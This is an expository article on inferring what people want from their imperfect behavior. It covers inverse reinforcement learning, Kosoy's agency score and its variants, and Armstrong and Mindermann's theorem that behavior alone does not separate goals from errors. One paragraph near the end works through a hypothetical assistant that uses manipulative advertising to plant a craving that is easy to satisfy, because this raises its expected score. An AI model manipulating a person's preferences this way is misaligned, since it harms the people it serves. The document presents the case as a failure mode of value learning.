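# Modeling people as partly competent optimizers when inferring what they want

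## What it means to model a person as a partly competent optimizer

Economists, psychologists and AI researchers all try to infer what people want from what they do. AI researchers do this because a program that acts for someone needs that person's goals, and nobody can write their goals down in full. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) describes inference from behavior as the main method researchers use to teach human values to AI systems. People make mistakes, so anyone who infers goals from behavior has to assume something about how the mistakes relate to the goals. One approach, developed mainly by the AI safety researcher Vanessa Kosoy, treats the person as a partly competent optimizer, meaning someone whose behavior serves their goals well, though not as well as possible, and whose errors need no separate description.

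A woman can drive to her sister's house in 40 minutes on the highway or 60 on the old road, and one Friday she takes the old road. She may have missed the turn, never heard of the highway, or wrongly believed it was jammed. She may know both roads and have taken the old one out of habit, without comparing them. Or she may like the old road. An assistant planning her next trip should choose the highway unless she likes the old road, but a single drive is consistent with all of these explanations. The machine-learning researchers Steinhardt and Evans give a similar example, in which someone walks to a cafe that has already closed. A program that assumes the walker knew the opening hours will infer that the walker wanted a walk.

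### The vocabulary, with one driver

A policy is a rule that specifies what an agent does in every situation it could face. "Take the highway unless the radio reports a jam" is a policy, and one Friday drive shows only a small part of it. A utility function assigns each outcome or history a number, which is higher when the agent wants it more. One example is the negative of the number of minutes spent driving, which assigns −40 to a 40-minute drive on a clear highway.

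The driver does not know the traffic in advance, so she has to compare the roads by expected utility, which is the average of the utilities of the possible outcomes, each weighted by the agent's credence in it. In the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, the agent chooses the act with the highest expected utility. Suppose a jam lengthens the highway drive to 90 minutes and she thinks a jam has a 20% chance. The highway then has expected utility −(0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 90) = −50, which is better than −60 for the old road. If she thinks a jam has a 50% chance, the highway drops to −65 and the old road is better. The two roads tie at 40%. These probabilities are her prior over environments, meaning the probabilities an agent gives to different ways the world might work before it learns more. Whether taking the highway is an error therefore depends on her prior.

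Regret is the utility an agent loses compared with the best policy, for a stated world or set of worlds. Always taking the old road gives her 20 minutes of regret on a clear day and none on a jammed one. Always taking the highway gives her none on a clear day and 30 minutes on a jammed one. The old-road habit is therefore better in the worst case, but worse in expected utility if the chance of a jam is 20%. The claim that she "does fairly well" has a definite meaning only if it specifies which measure is used.

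Last, the description complexity of something is the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies it. A program for "minimize driving time" is short. A utility function that awards a point for each turn she made, on each date, needs a program about as long as the record of her turns. Changing the programming language changes these lengths by at most a fixed amount, which matters little for long programs but can matter a good deal for short ones.

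### Inverse reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning starts from a reward function, which attaches numbers to states and actions so that their sum over time is the utility, and searches for a policy that collects a lot of reward. Inverse reinforcement learning runs the other way, from behavior to reward. In the standard setup, which Steinhardt and Evans review, the researcher knows the states the world can be in, the actions open to the person, and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. For the driver these are junctions, turns and a road map. The data are pairs of a state *s* and the action *a* the person took there. A Bayesian version gives each reward function *R* a weight:

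P(*R* | data) ∝ P(*R*) × π_R(*a*₁ | *s*₁) × π_R(*a*₂ | *s*₂) × …

Here P(*R*) is how plausible *R* was beforehand, and π_R is the policy that a person with reward function *R* would follow. All assumptions about the person's mistakes are part of π_R.

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) makes the simplest assumption, that the observed behavior is optimal. If the person's policy is optimal, then at each state no other action would have led to more reward. For a known policy and map, that condition is a set of linear inequalities on the rewards, which a computer can solve quickly by linear programming. The assumption also suited apprenticeship, one of the uses Ng and Russell had in mind, where a machine learns a skill from someone who already has it. For example, the way a good driver parks a car is close enough to optimal.

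Even when a person behaves optimally, more than one reward can explain the behavior. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, including the observed one. Ng and Russell therefore added tie-breaking rules. They favored rewards under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by as much as possible. As The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains, they also penalized the total size of the rewards so that only a few states would have nonzero rewards. Two decades later, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch again pointed out that even perfect information about optimal behavior does not identify the reward. When the person also makes mistakes, this adds to the ambiguity.

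And people do make them. Rohin Shah, who worked on learning human biases, recalled on the podcast AXRP (2020) that all the existing techniques had assumed optimal humans, which he called "clearly false". This slightly overstates the history, since Steinhardt and Evans describe the usual assumption as including some random noise in the policy. But adding noise to optimal behavior is only a small departure from assuming that people are optimal.

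### Random noise and lists of biases

The noise approach assumes that π_R sometimes picks worse actions. In its most common form, the Boltzmann model, worse errors are less likely. This works well for the missed turn, but less well for a mistake that recurs by a rule. Steinhardt and Evans built a small simulation that shows the problem.

Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper. A day of work lowers her utility by 1 unit, and finishing brings a reward of unknown size that shrinks slightly with each day of delay. A fully rational Alice would do the task on day one or never. The simulated Alice cares about the task but waits until the last possible day. Steinhardt and Evans fitted two models to her choices. One assumed optimal choice plus an unknown amount of noise. The other also allowed hyperbolic discounting, a pattern in which people weigh immediate effort and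 rewards far too heavily against later ones. After six days of waiting, the noise model put nearly all its probability on a reward too small to justify the work, wrongly implying that Alice did not care about the task. When she finished at the deadline, the model could fit the whole episode only by treating her choices as very noisy, so its estimate of the reward jumped back to about where it had started. The model with discounting never assigned high probability to her not caring.

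That result favors modeling particular biases explicitly, if one knows which biases to include. Psychologists have documented many, including framing effects, loss aversion, anchoring and misjudged probabilities. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, object that any such list depends on the current state of psychology, and that a bias missing from the list will distort the inferred preferences. The biases could instead be learned from data along with the goals, but this requires some restriction on what form they can take. Otherwise, many different pairings of goals and errors will fit the data.

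Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, argued that finding a reasonable account of what a person wants is an unsolved problem even with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what the person would do after any sequence of observations. A perfectly accurate model of the person only lets a machine imitate them. To do better than the person, the machine needs an error model that specifies which parts of the behavior to disregard. Christiano called the error model "the main affair" and doubted that writing one down would be any easier than writing down a complete model of human behavior.

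### Assuming only that the person does fairly well

If Christiano is right about how hard error models are to build, Kosoy's approach in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) is attractive because it doesn't need one.

V(π, *U*) is the expected utility of policy π under utility function *U* and a given prior over environments. A policy π is fully optimal if no other policy π′ has a higher V(π′, *U*). The competence assumption requires only that few policies do at least as well as π, and Kosoy's agency score measures how few, in bits. Suppose a drive has ten forks, with a fast and a slow road at each, and every slow road adds the same delay. A driver who takes the slow road at one fork is not optimal, but whatever the reason for her mistake, only 11 of the 1,024 possible routes, including hers, are at least as fast as hers.

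High performance on some utility function is too weak a test of whether an agent is an optimizer, because every policy maximizes some utility function, as Shah points out in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*. For any policy, we can define a function that equals 1 when the agent does what the policy prescribes and 0 otherwise. By that test, even a rock is an optimizer, since it perfectly maximizes a function that rewards lying still. Kosoy therefore also requires that the interpretation not be contrived, and enforces this with a penalty for description complexity. A function built from the policy contains a copy of it, so the penalty for its length cancels whatever it gains in performance. "Wants to arrive soon" is short and still accounts for nearly all the driver's turns. Whether a complexity penalty is enough to rule out contrived interpretations is disputed, and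 Mindermann and Armstrong argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that it is not.

In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy argues that people recognize irrational behavior as irrational, and that learning about it changes what they do unless the matter is too minor to bother with. She takes this as a sign that the irrationality is a shortfall in performance rather than part of their preferences, and attributes it to some mix of limited computing power or information, error terms that vanish in the relevant limit, and noise from outside the person's reasoning. This seems right for arithmetic slips and for the driver who had never heard of the highway. Procrastination fits less well, since many people know they procrastinate and still do it.

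The approach does not model how errors arise, so it gives no probability for the driver's next wrong turn. It also does not identify individual actions as mistakes until someone has settled on a utility function. Kosoy starts from the case where the person's prior beliefs are already known. Without that knowledge, a driver who takes the old road may want to arrive soon and expect jams on other routes, or may just like the old road.

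Kosoy also acknowledges that one can presumably infer the utility function more or less exactly only as the person's competence grows without bound, and an assistant could not improve on a person that competent. At any lower level of competence, errors in the inferred goal might cancel the gains from pursuing it better. Her remedy is to give the assistant an advantage the person lacks, such as additional actions or observations. In practice, several candidate utility functions remain plausible after the scoring, and someone still has to decide what to do with them.

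Christiano's doubts also apply to this approach. He suspects that the most likely principled answer to what the human brain optimizes is something like reproductive success, which is not what anyone is looking for. That is a fair warning about asking what shaped the brain, but it is less clearly a problem for a score based on what people actually do, because someone who chooses to have no children does badly at maximizing reproductive success.

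### Simon, Dennett and an early forum post

The idea that people are competent but not optimal is much older than AI safety. From the 1950s on, Herbert Simon, whom Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite, described human rationality as bounded. People satisfice, meaning they take an option that is good enough, whereas the theory of rational choice would have them find the best. For many everyday decisions, finding the best option is computationally out of reach. Later researchers turned this into a theory of the best use of limited thinking. Russell called his version bounded optimality, and the psychologist Tom Griffiths, in *Humans*, calls a closely related idea resource rationality. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend resource rationality as a principle for generating error models, partly because it gives more weight to choices people made after longer deliberation. It is a stronger assumption than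 Kosoy's, since it requires people's shortcuts to be sensible given their limits. Simon and his successors are also concerned with how people search and when they stop, while Kosoy's score measures only how well the resulting policy does.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed predicting a system's behavior by taking the intentional stance, which means treating the system as a rational agent, working out what beliefs and desires it ought to have given its situation, and expecting it to act on them. *Grokking the Intentional Stance* (jbkjr, 2021) summarizes his position as holding that no observer-independent fact settles whether something is an agent, but that how well the stance predicts its behavior is an objective matter. Dennett starts by assuming perfect rationality and revises downward as needed, which resembles looking for a goal that a person pursues imperfectly.

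His test is prediction, however, which can be a poor guide to goals. Steinhardt and Evans describe a person who does a boring task for 99 days to achieve something important on day 100. The theory that this person enjoys boring tasks predicts correctly 99% of the time. A theory with the correct goal and slightly wrong details could easily predict less accurately. Kosoy's test is attainment, meaning how much of the goal the behavior achieves compared with what other behavior would have achieved.

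*Inferring Values from Imperfect Optimizers*, a late 2012 post on the forum LessWrong, described the problem her proposal has to solve. If a researcher takes an ideal optimizer and looks for the simplest utility function that makes its output match human behavior, the best match will include confirmation bias, scope insensitivity and other biases as things people want. It helps to build every known bias into the optimizer first, but any bias the researcher missed still ends up in the utility function, perhaps permanently.

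Kosoy's approach lists no biases, so in the post's terms it misses all of them. It can still tolerate some errors because it does not require a perfect match between behavior and goal. If the driver makes wrong turns at scattered places over fifty trips, no short utility function rewards exactly those turns, and "wants to arrive soon" can remain the best explanation with a somewhat lower score. But suppose every wrong turn takes her past the same bakery. "Wants to pass the bakery" is also short, and her wrong turns achieve it very well, even if she never stops there and only drifts that way because she used to work next door. This leaves open which departures from the best policy the competence assumption can tolerate while still pointing to the right goal, and whether the inference would mistake a wrong goal for the person's own when her errors always favor it.

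## Kosoy's agency score: counting the policies that do at least as well

The mistakes that the competence assumption can tolerate depend on how Kosoy measures competence. She has published three versions of the measure, and in all of them a person's behavior scores highly on a goal when policies that do at least as well are rare or require long descriptions.

A hypothetical clerk makes 100 yes/no decisions. Goal A awards one point for each right answer, and the clerk gets 90 points. If the 100 questions never change, a policy is just a list of 100 answers, and there are 2¹⁰⁰ such lists, or about 1.27 × 10³⁰. A list does at least as well as the clerk's if it has ten errors or fewer, and adding up the ways to make zero to ten errors gives about 1.94 × 10¹³ lists. A uniform baseline gives every list the same probability, so the share of policies that do at least as well is about 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁷.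 The agency score g is minus the base-2 logarithm of this share, which is 55.9 bits, so someone who answered by flipping coins would do at least as well as the clerk about as often as a coin comes up heads 56 times in a row.

| Right answers out of 100 | g, in bits |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0.9 |
| 60 | 5.1 |
| 70 | 14.6 |
| 80 | 30.7 |
| 90 | 55.9 |
| 95 | 73.8 |
| 100 | 100 |

A perfect clerk scores 100 bits because only one of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible lists does as well. Going from 90 right answers to 100 adds 44 bits, which is more than going from 50 to 80 adds.

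### Goal-directed intelligence and the price of computation

Kosoy first defined the measure in a forum comment, where she called it goal-directed intelligence. She wanted to know whether behavior alone can show that an agent has goals and what those goals are.

Kosoy started from the test that calls a policy goal-directed if it is optimal for some utility function and some prior over environments. Even a rock passes this test. A contrived prior can make a policy pass as easily as a contrived utility function can. For example, an agent that always turns left is behaving optimally if it believes every right turn leads to disaster. A workable definition therefore has to limit the complexity of the beliefs as well as the goal.

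An optimal policy is at most slightly more complex to describe than its goal and prior together, because "the best policy for this goal and this prior" already describes it. So although description complexity seems like the natural limit, describing such an agent by what it wants and believes can't save many bits. For example, a program for perfect chess needs only a few lines of code to search every continuation to the end of the game and pick the best move. No computer could finish running that program, but its length doesn't reflect that.

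What is hard about perfect chess is the computation, so Kosoy put a price on computation. She represents a policy as a machine with finitely many internal states, which runs on a logic circuit that some program prints out. The compute-priced complexity C of the policy is a weighted sum of five quantities:

- the length of the program
- the size of the circuit, which stands for running time
- the memory the circuit needs
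- the time the program takes to produce the circuit
- the memory the program needs to produce the circuit

The last two correspond to the resources used to train a machine-learning system, and the circuit's own time and memory correspond to the resources used to run it afterwards. The weights set how much each quantity counts, and Kosoy suggests fixing the weight of program length at 1. Running times enter the total as logarithms. Finding an *n*-bit answer by trying every possibility takes about 2ⁿ steps, and the logarithm of that is *n*, so searching for the answer adds about as much to the total as writing it into the program.

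A policy π then has goal-directed intelligence of at least g if there are a utility function *U* and a prior ζ such that every policy π′ that does at least as well as π satisfies

C(π′) ≥ C(*U*) + D(ζ) + g

D(ζ) is a penalty for unusual beliefs. It is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between ζ and a default prior that favors environments with low C. This divergence is a standard measure, in bits, of how far apart two probability distributions are. Matching the agent takes at least g bits more than stating its goal and beliefs. The bits needed to state the goal have already been subtracted from g, but not from the clerk's 55.9 bits.

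Kosoy notes that, with the goal and the prior held fixed, her measure is essentially what the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky called optimization power. Yudkowsky looked at how small a fraction of possible outcomes are at least as good as the one an agent brings about, and Kosoy treats the policy as the outcome.

She later corrected her claim that the definition would be trivial without a penalty for computation. It isn't trivial if the prior is rich enough. The Solomonoff prior covers every computable environment and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. The mixture is uncomputable even though each environment in it is computable, so no program can carry out "the best policy for this goal and the Solomonoff prior". That phrase therefore no longer provides a short program for the optimal policy, and matching a very good policy may take a very long program. One can then replace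 C with plain description complexity K without making the definition trivial.

### A score relative to a baseline

Kosoy's next version belongs to infra-Bayesian physicalism, a theory she developed with Alexander Appel. The theory treats an agent as one of the programs that the universe runs, where most theories of agents put the agent outside the environment. Trainees in the research program SERI MATS, who planned to study the definition, put it into words in *project proposal testing the ibp definition of agent*: intelligence is the negative logarithm of the probability that a random policy is better than the agent's own. Kosoy wrote the formula for losses, where lower is better. With the sign reversed, so that it applies to utilities, it becomes

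g(π | *U*) = −log₂ Pr[V(π′, *U*) ≥ V(π, *U*)], with π′ drawn from the baseline ξ

V is expected utility under the prior, as before. This formula gives the clerk's 55.9 bits. It has no term for the complexity of the goal, and it does not specify a baseline, although Kosoy suggests one that favors simple policies.

The formula counts ties against the agent. If *U* is zero everywhere, every policy does at least as well as every other, so the share is 1 and g is 0. Kosoy therefore doesn't need a tie-breaking rule like Ng and Russell's to exclude the all-zero reward.

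### ADAM

The 2023 version in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* is the Algorithmic Descriptive Agency Measure, or ADAM. Kosoy wanted a theory for identifying which systems are agents, and what kind, without assuming a utility function at the start. The best-known earlier measure, by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, scores a policy by its expected reward under the Solomonoff prior. It assumes that the reward is one of the agent's observations, which greatly restricts the goals it can cover. It also depends heavily on which universal Turing machine (a general-purpose computer) is used to define program length.

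That dependence on the choice of machine is severe. Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that an unlucky or adversarial choice can make AIXI, Hutter's model of an ideal agent, misbehave drastically. AIXI gets the highest possible score on the Legg–Hutter measure, yet it may repeat one action forever because, under its prior, any other action leads to an inescapable hell. Changing the machine shifts description complexity by at most a constant, but Leike and Hutter concluded that Legg–Hutter intelligence is entirely subjective.

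ADAM makes the prior part of the interpretation, so that whoever interprets the behavior has to pay for it:

g(π) = sup over *U* and *M* of [ min K(π′) − K(*U*, *M*) ]

*M* is a universal Turing machine that determines a Solomonoff prior. The minimum is over all policies π′ that do at least as well as π on *U* under that prior. K(*U*, *M*) is the length of the shortest program that specifies both the goal and the machine. The formula therefore picks the goal and prior that maximize the complexity of the simplest policy that does at least as well as the agent, minus K(*U*, *M*).

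Kosoy lists four properties of this measure:

- AIXI has infinite g, because no computable policy does as well.
- A computable policy has a g no higher than its own description complexity, up to a constant. The reason is that π does at least as well as itself, so the minimum cannot exceed K(π). Kosoy reads g as roughly how many of the bits needed to describe a policy contribute to its agency.
- There are computable policies with g as high as one likes, for which nearly all the bits contribute.
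- Changing the reference machine changes g only by a constant.

A policy with a long description can still have a low score. A list of 100 coin flips takes about 100 bits to describe, but it almost certainly doesn't do well on any short goal. Kosoy conjectures that, in general, we shouldn't expect a simple program run on random input to produce much agency.

A commenter found a weakness in ADAM, using a partly heuristic argument. Take a program that approximates AIXI for some goal *U*, with a number *n* that sets how much computation it may use. Its length is the length of the general algorithm, plus K(*U*), plus the length of a description of *n*. Some enormous numbers have very short descriptions. For example, the Ackermann function grows so fast that an input of a few bits specifies more steps than any physical computer could take. The resulting policy would pursue *U* with almost unlimited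 skill, yet its program is only slightly longer than the statement of *U*, so its net score on *U* is tiny. Kosoy replied that she was aware of this and regards ADAM with plain K as only a toy model. A realistic version would use C or something like it. Her correction is mathematically right, but a practical version of the score would again have to penalize computation.

### Weighing candidate goals against each other

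To infer a goal, one has to compare scores across utility functions. Kosoy proposed a rule for this in a talk on PreDCA, her plan for an assistant that works out its user's goals from the user's behavior. The SERI MATS trainees restate the rule in *project proposal testing the ibp definition of agent*. The weight of a utility function is

P(*U*) ∝ 2^(−K(*U*)) ÷ Pr[V(π′, *U*) ≥ V(π, *U*)]

The numerator is larger for goals that are shorter to state. The denominator, 2^(−g), is the baseline share of policies that do at least as well as the person's. The base-2 logarithm of a goal's weight is therefore g − K(*U*).

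We can interpret the division by imagining that a person with goal *U* picks a policy at random from the baseline, restricted to policies that reach a certain level of performance. The probability of picking π is then its baseline probability divided by the share of policies that reach the level. This probability is highest when we set the level at exactly what π attained. The baseline probability of π is the same whatever the goal, so dropping it from the comparison leaves Kosoy's rule. This interpretation therefore assumes very little about errors. With a uniform baseline, any pattern of mistakes that still reaches the level is as likely as any other.

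Suppose goal A takes 20 bits to state. The clerk's log weight for it is 55.9 − 20 = 35.9, and a perfect clerk's would be 80. A rival goal B takes only 10 bits to state, but the clerk got only 60 answers right by its standard, so its log weight is 5.1 − 10 = −4.9. Goal A is ahead by nearly 41 bits, a factor of almost two trillion, even though it takes longer to state and the clerk made ten errors in pursuing it.

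Luck is also unlikely to produce a high log weight. A policy drawn at random from the baseline has at most a 2^(−*s*) chance of scoring at least *s* bits on a given goal, because it must land in the top 2^(−*s*) of the ranking. To reach a log weight of *t* on a goal *U*, it must score at least K(*U*) + *t* bits, which has a chance of at most 2^(−K(*U*) − *t*). Summing over all utility functions shows that the chance of reaching *t* on even one goal is at most 2^(−*t*), since the terms 2^(−K(*U*)) add up to no more than 1 under the usual convention that no program is the beginning of another. So the chance that coin flips would produce a log weight of at least 35.9 for even one goal is at most about 1 in 60 billion.

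That calculation rules out random answers, but it does not establish that A is what the clerk wants. Kosoy was optimistic that some formula of this kind is correct, but she called this one her best guess after thinking about it for a short time. She said she would be much more confident if there were theorems showing that it behaves sensibly.

### "Do what a copy of my brain would do"

One objection to PreDCA is that its rule may overfit. A person achieves the goal "do what a copy of my brain would do" perfectly with every action, mistakes included. Stating this goal takes no more bits than specifying the brain, so if the brain's behavior has a short enough description, this goal scores higher than the person's real goal.

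This can happen with the clerk. Suppose a 50-bit program generates all 100 of his answers, including the ten errors. The goal "act as this program does" takes about 50 bits to state, and the clerk achieves it perfectly, so g is 100 and the log weight is 50. Goal A's log weight is 35.9. With a uniform baseline, the contrived goal's log weight is therefore about 14 bits higher than goal A's.

Even when the errors have no pattern, A leads by only a few bits. Specifying which ten of the 100 decisions are exceptions takes 44 bits, so the goal "A, except on these ten" takes about 64 bits, plus a few to say that there are exceptions and how many. Its log weight is 100 − 64 = 36, minus those few bits. A's lead is small because a perfect fit adds 44 bits to the score, almost exactly the number needed to list the errors. If the errors follow a rule that takes far fewer bits to state than the list,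 as systematic errors do, A loses.

The problem is the uniform baseline. A log weight of 50 correctly shows that the clerk's answers are very unlikely to be coin flips, since a 50-bit program generated them. But a short program need not have a goal, and the contrived goal scores well because the answers are compressible.

A simplicity baseline removes that credit. It gives each policy a probability of roughly 2 to the minus its description complexity, as if someone had typed a program at random. The clerk's own policy now has a probability of about 2⁻⁵⁰. Because that policy does at least as well as itself on any goal, the share of policies that do at least as well is at least about 2⁻⁵⁰, and g is at most about 50. The contrived goal takes 50 bits to describe, so its log weight is at most about zero. For any person and any program, copying the behavior into the goal adds as many bits to the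 goal's description as it could add to g.

Kosoy gave essentially this reply when a commenter on her original definition pointed out that a small wrapper turns any contrived reward function back into the policy. In her framework, a policy shows high intelligence only if some other goal gives a much simpler explanation of it than the policy's own description.

There are other ways to weaken the contrived goal. The rule trades one bit of competence for one bit of complexity, and nobody has shown that this is the right exchange rate. If a bit of competence counted for less than about 0.68 bits of complexity, A would beat the 50-bit program even with a uniform baseline. Because people are known to be imperfect, one could also penalize any goal that makes a person look flawless, as the contrived goal always does. These changes help in the example, but unlike the simplicity baseline, they require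 someone to choose a number that describes how competent people are.

#### What the simplicity baseline does to the real goal

Unfortunately, the same change can also remove A's lead. If a 20-bit statement of A is enough to work out the right answers, then a program of little more than 20 bits can get all 100 decisions right by giving the right answers under A. A simplicity baseline gives this program a probability of around 2⁻²⁰. The clerk's g on A is then at most a little over 20 bits, and the log weight of A is at most a few bits. The log weights of both goals are then near zero, and the difference between them depends on details of the programming language.

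This is the same problem as in the chess example. Whenever the optimal policy is about as short to describe as the goal, the credit for doing well at the goal is at most slightly larger than the penalty for the goal's description length. Kosoy's correction about the Solomonoff prior doesn't help, because the clerk's questions are known and the best answers are computable.

Adding bits for computation does help, provided the right answers are hard to find. Suppose the person who sets the questions knows the answers, but anyone else has to search through about 2⁴⁰ possibilities. If each doubling of the running time adds one bit, the search adds 40 bits, so the program that gets every answer right takes about 60. The clerk uses a rule of thumb that takes 50 bits, computation included, and gets 90 right. If no method that takes fewer bits does as well, his g on A is about 50 and the log weight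 is about 30. The goal of acting as his own program does still has a log weight of about zero.

| Log weight | Uniform baseline | Simplicity baseline, length only | Simplicity baseline, computation priced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal A | 35.9 | at most a few bits | about 30 |
| "Act as this program does" | 50 | about 0 or less | about 0 or less |

Kosoy's argument that the definition has content rests on this kind of case, where solving a problem takes far more computation than evaluating the utility function or simulating the environment. The score has a gap to measure only in such cases. She also expects that assuming computation is scarcer should lower an agent's score by at most a constant, so an agent that counts as very intelligent when computation is plentiful should still count as very intelligent when it is scarce.

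However, much of what people do to get what they want is easy, and a simplicity baseline gives little credit for it. If a driver takes the highway on every clear day, her choices add almost nothing to the weight of the goal of arriving soon, even though they look like good evidence for it, because "take the faster road" is hardly more complex than the goal itself. Under a uniform baseline, each choice between two roads would add about one bit. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy accepts a version of this limit by granting that there is no canonical way to assign a utility function to a rock. People may score highly over a lifetime of planning and problem-solving, but an assistant that sees only their errands would have much less evidence of what they want.

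### Getting the numbers in practice

The clerk's example assumes that A takes 20 bits and his program 50. For real goals, nobody can calculate such figures in general, because no program computes description complexity. Searching can turn up a shorter program and lower the estimate, but nobody can confirm in general that it is the shortest. If someone found a way to state A in 15 bits, its log weight would rise by five, even though the clerk had done nothing new. The choice of programming language also affects the lengths, and a ten-bit change in the difference between two goals' lengths changes their relative weight by a factor of about a thousand.

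A complexity measure that penalizes compute use is better in principle. If using any resource adds to a program's penalty, a program that runs too long is certain to score worse than one already found, so a search for the program with the lowest penalty can abandon it and will eventually finish. But the search has to try exponentially many programs. When Kosoy first defined g, she listed the difficulty of evaluating it as an open question.

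The share of policies that do at least as well is also hard to estimate. The clerk's share has a simple formula because his decisions are separate and worth one point each. Without the formula, someone would need to sample about 65 million billion random lists to expect one that did as well as his. For a person acting in the world, evaluating even one alternative policy means predicting how their life would have gone under it.

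The formula also requires the person's whole policy, including what they would do in situations that never arise. The clerk's 100 answers are his whole policy by assumption, but watching a real person reveals only what they do in the situations they encounter. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy proposes that the assistant infer which programs the universe is running, use ADAM to pick out the ones that are agents, and read the person's policy from their program. She says she doesn't know how this would work out in practice for humans.

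## Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem: why behavior alone does not separate goals from errors

Someone could know a person's complete policy, and so predict what that person would do in every situation, without knowing what the person wants. In 2018, Armstrong and Mindermann proved that a complete policy is compatible with every possible goal. They also argued that preferring simple explanations does not rule out absurd ones.

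### Planners and rewards

In Armstrong and Mindermann's setting, an observer fully understands the environment in which a person acts and knows the person's policy π exactly, so watching longer would reveal nothing new. Rewards lie between −1 and 1. A planner is a function that maps a reward function to a policy, so it contains all of the person's skill, ignorance and bias. A planner *p* and a reward function *R* explain π if *p*(*R*) = π.

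The theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into π. One such planner returns π whatever reward function it receives, which is the whole proof. Researchers call results like this no-free-lunch theorems because they show that no method of inference works without assumptions. The clerk who gets 90 of 100 answers right may want right answers and slip ten times, want wrong answers and be terrible at producing them, or not care about the answers at all.

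Bayesian inference doesn't get around this. The probability of the policy given a reward function is an average over planners:

P(π | *R*) = Σₚ P(π | *R*, *p*) × P(*p*)

The weights P(*p*) are the prior probabilities of the different ways of being rational or irrational, and we can't infer them from the clerk's behavior. Mindermann and Armstrong see this as a case of David Hume's principle that no "ought" follows from an "is" without further assumptions.

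Researchers already knew of milder ways in which behavior leaves rewards ambiguous. Doubling every reward, for example, doesn't change which actions are best. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a more troublesome example, in which the estimated reward for an action is the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it. This estimate always fits the behavior because it counts the value of everything that happens later as part of the immediate reward. If a driver takes the highway to get home, the estimate assigns a reward to being on the highway, and that reward would still favor the highway if it led somewhere else.

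Watching the same driver on a second map exposes this mistake. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites a 2021 proof that two environments identify the reward up to a constant if their dynamics differ enough. But such proofs assume a known link between rewards and choices. If the planner is unknown, more environments may not help, since a planner that ignores its reward can produce the observed behavior on every map.

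### Four bad explanations of the clerk

Some wrong explanations are very easy to construct. Armstrong and Mindermann call three of them degenerate, and they get a fourth by reversing both halves of the true explanation. The last column shows what would happen if an assistant took over the clerk's 100 decisions and maximized the inferred reward.

| Planner | Reward function | Right answers from the assistant |
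|---|---|---|
| Ignores the reward and follows the clerk's policy | Zero everywhere | Any number, since nothing matters |
| Picks the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for doing what the clerk would do, otherwise 0 | 90 |
| Picks the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for doing what the clerk would do, otherwise 0 | 10 |
| The clerk's real planner, reversed | −1 for each right answer | 0 |

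All four explanations predict the clerk's behavior perfectly. An assistant that adopts the second is useless because it copies his ten errors. One that adopts the third contradicts him every time, so it is right only in the ten cases he got wrong.

Hedging doesn't guarantee low regret either. Suppose the assistant knows only that the clerk wants either right answers or wrong ones, and it gets *k* of the 100 answers right. Its regret is 100 − *k* in the first case and *k* in the second. These add up to 100, so at least one is 50 or more. The same reasoning works for any reward function and its negative, so for any policy the assistant follows, some reward function makes its regret at least half the largest possible. Armstrong and Mindermann take this bound from work by Tom Everitt and colleagues on corrupted reward signals.

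An assistant that can change the person can do a different kind of harm, which Armstrong and Mindermann discuss in an appendix. Suppose honest help would bring someone 40 points. The assistant could instead use manipulative advertising to make them crave a product that is very easy to supply. That would leave them with 39.8 points by their original goal and 100 points by the new one. If the assistant assigns a 1% chance to the craving being what they wanted all along, the expected score from manipulation is 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 39.8 = 40.4 points, so the assistant manipulates them.

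### Why a preference for simplicity does not help

Giving simpler explanations more weight is the usual way around a no-free-lunch theorem, but here it favors the degenerate explanations. If a planner and reward function explain a policy, applying the planner to the reward function computes that policy, so no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. The degenerate explanations are only slightly longer than that program, because each adds only a few instructions to it.

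Suppose the shortest program for the clerk's answers takes 50 bits, and his real planner and goal together take 60. A prior that halves the weight for each extra bit favors each degenerate explanation over the real one by a factor of nearly a thousand. The reversed explanation differs from the real one only by two minus signs, so it takes about as many bits, and a simplicity prior barely distinguishes what a person wants from the opposite.

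These lengths depend on the programming language, and one could design a language in which the real explanation is a single character. Mindermann and Armstrong's result is for languages in which operations like reversing a sign have short programs. They also found that penalizing running time doesn't help, because a planner that ignores its reward runs about as fast as the policy itself. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex, as others suggested, doesn't help either, because one can divide the states into two groups and use one degenerate explanation for each, which splits the complexity in whatever proportion is required.

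Mindermann and Armstrong conjecture that the real explanation is longer than the degenerate ones, but they support this only informally. In one set of experiments on anchoring, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account of their planners would have to include how strong this effect is and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also differ in how they explain behavior and judge its rationality. American and Indian subjects explained the same behavior in systematically different ways. In experiments on the Allais paradox, where many people choose between gambles in a way that violates expected utility theory, subjects disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. A reasonable explanation of someone's behavior therefore seems to include judgments that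 the behavior doesn't determine.

A critic on LessWrong objected that this argument proves too much, because it would also apply to physics. The laws of physics and the initial state of the universe together generate everything we observe, but so does a degenerate pair, such as an empty initial state and a "law" that lists every event in history. Yet few people conclude that simplicity is useless in physics. The critic added that the real planner and goal may be the shortest way to generate a person's behavior, in which case the degenerate explanations would be slightly longer. Armstrong replied that physicists are trying to predict events, that the corresponding task for a person is to find the policy, and that dividing the policy into a planner and a goal is a further step.

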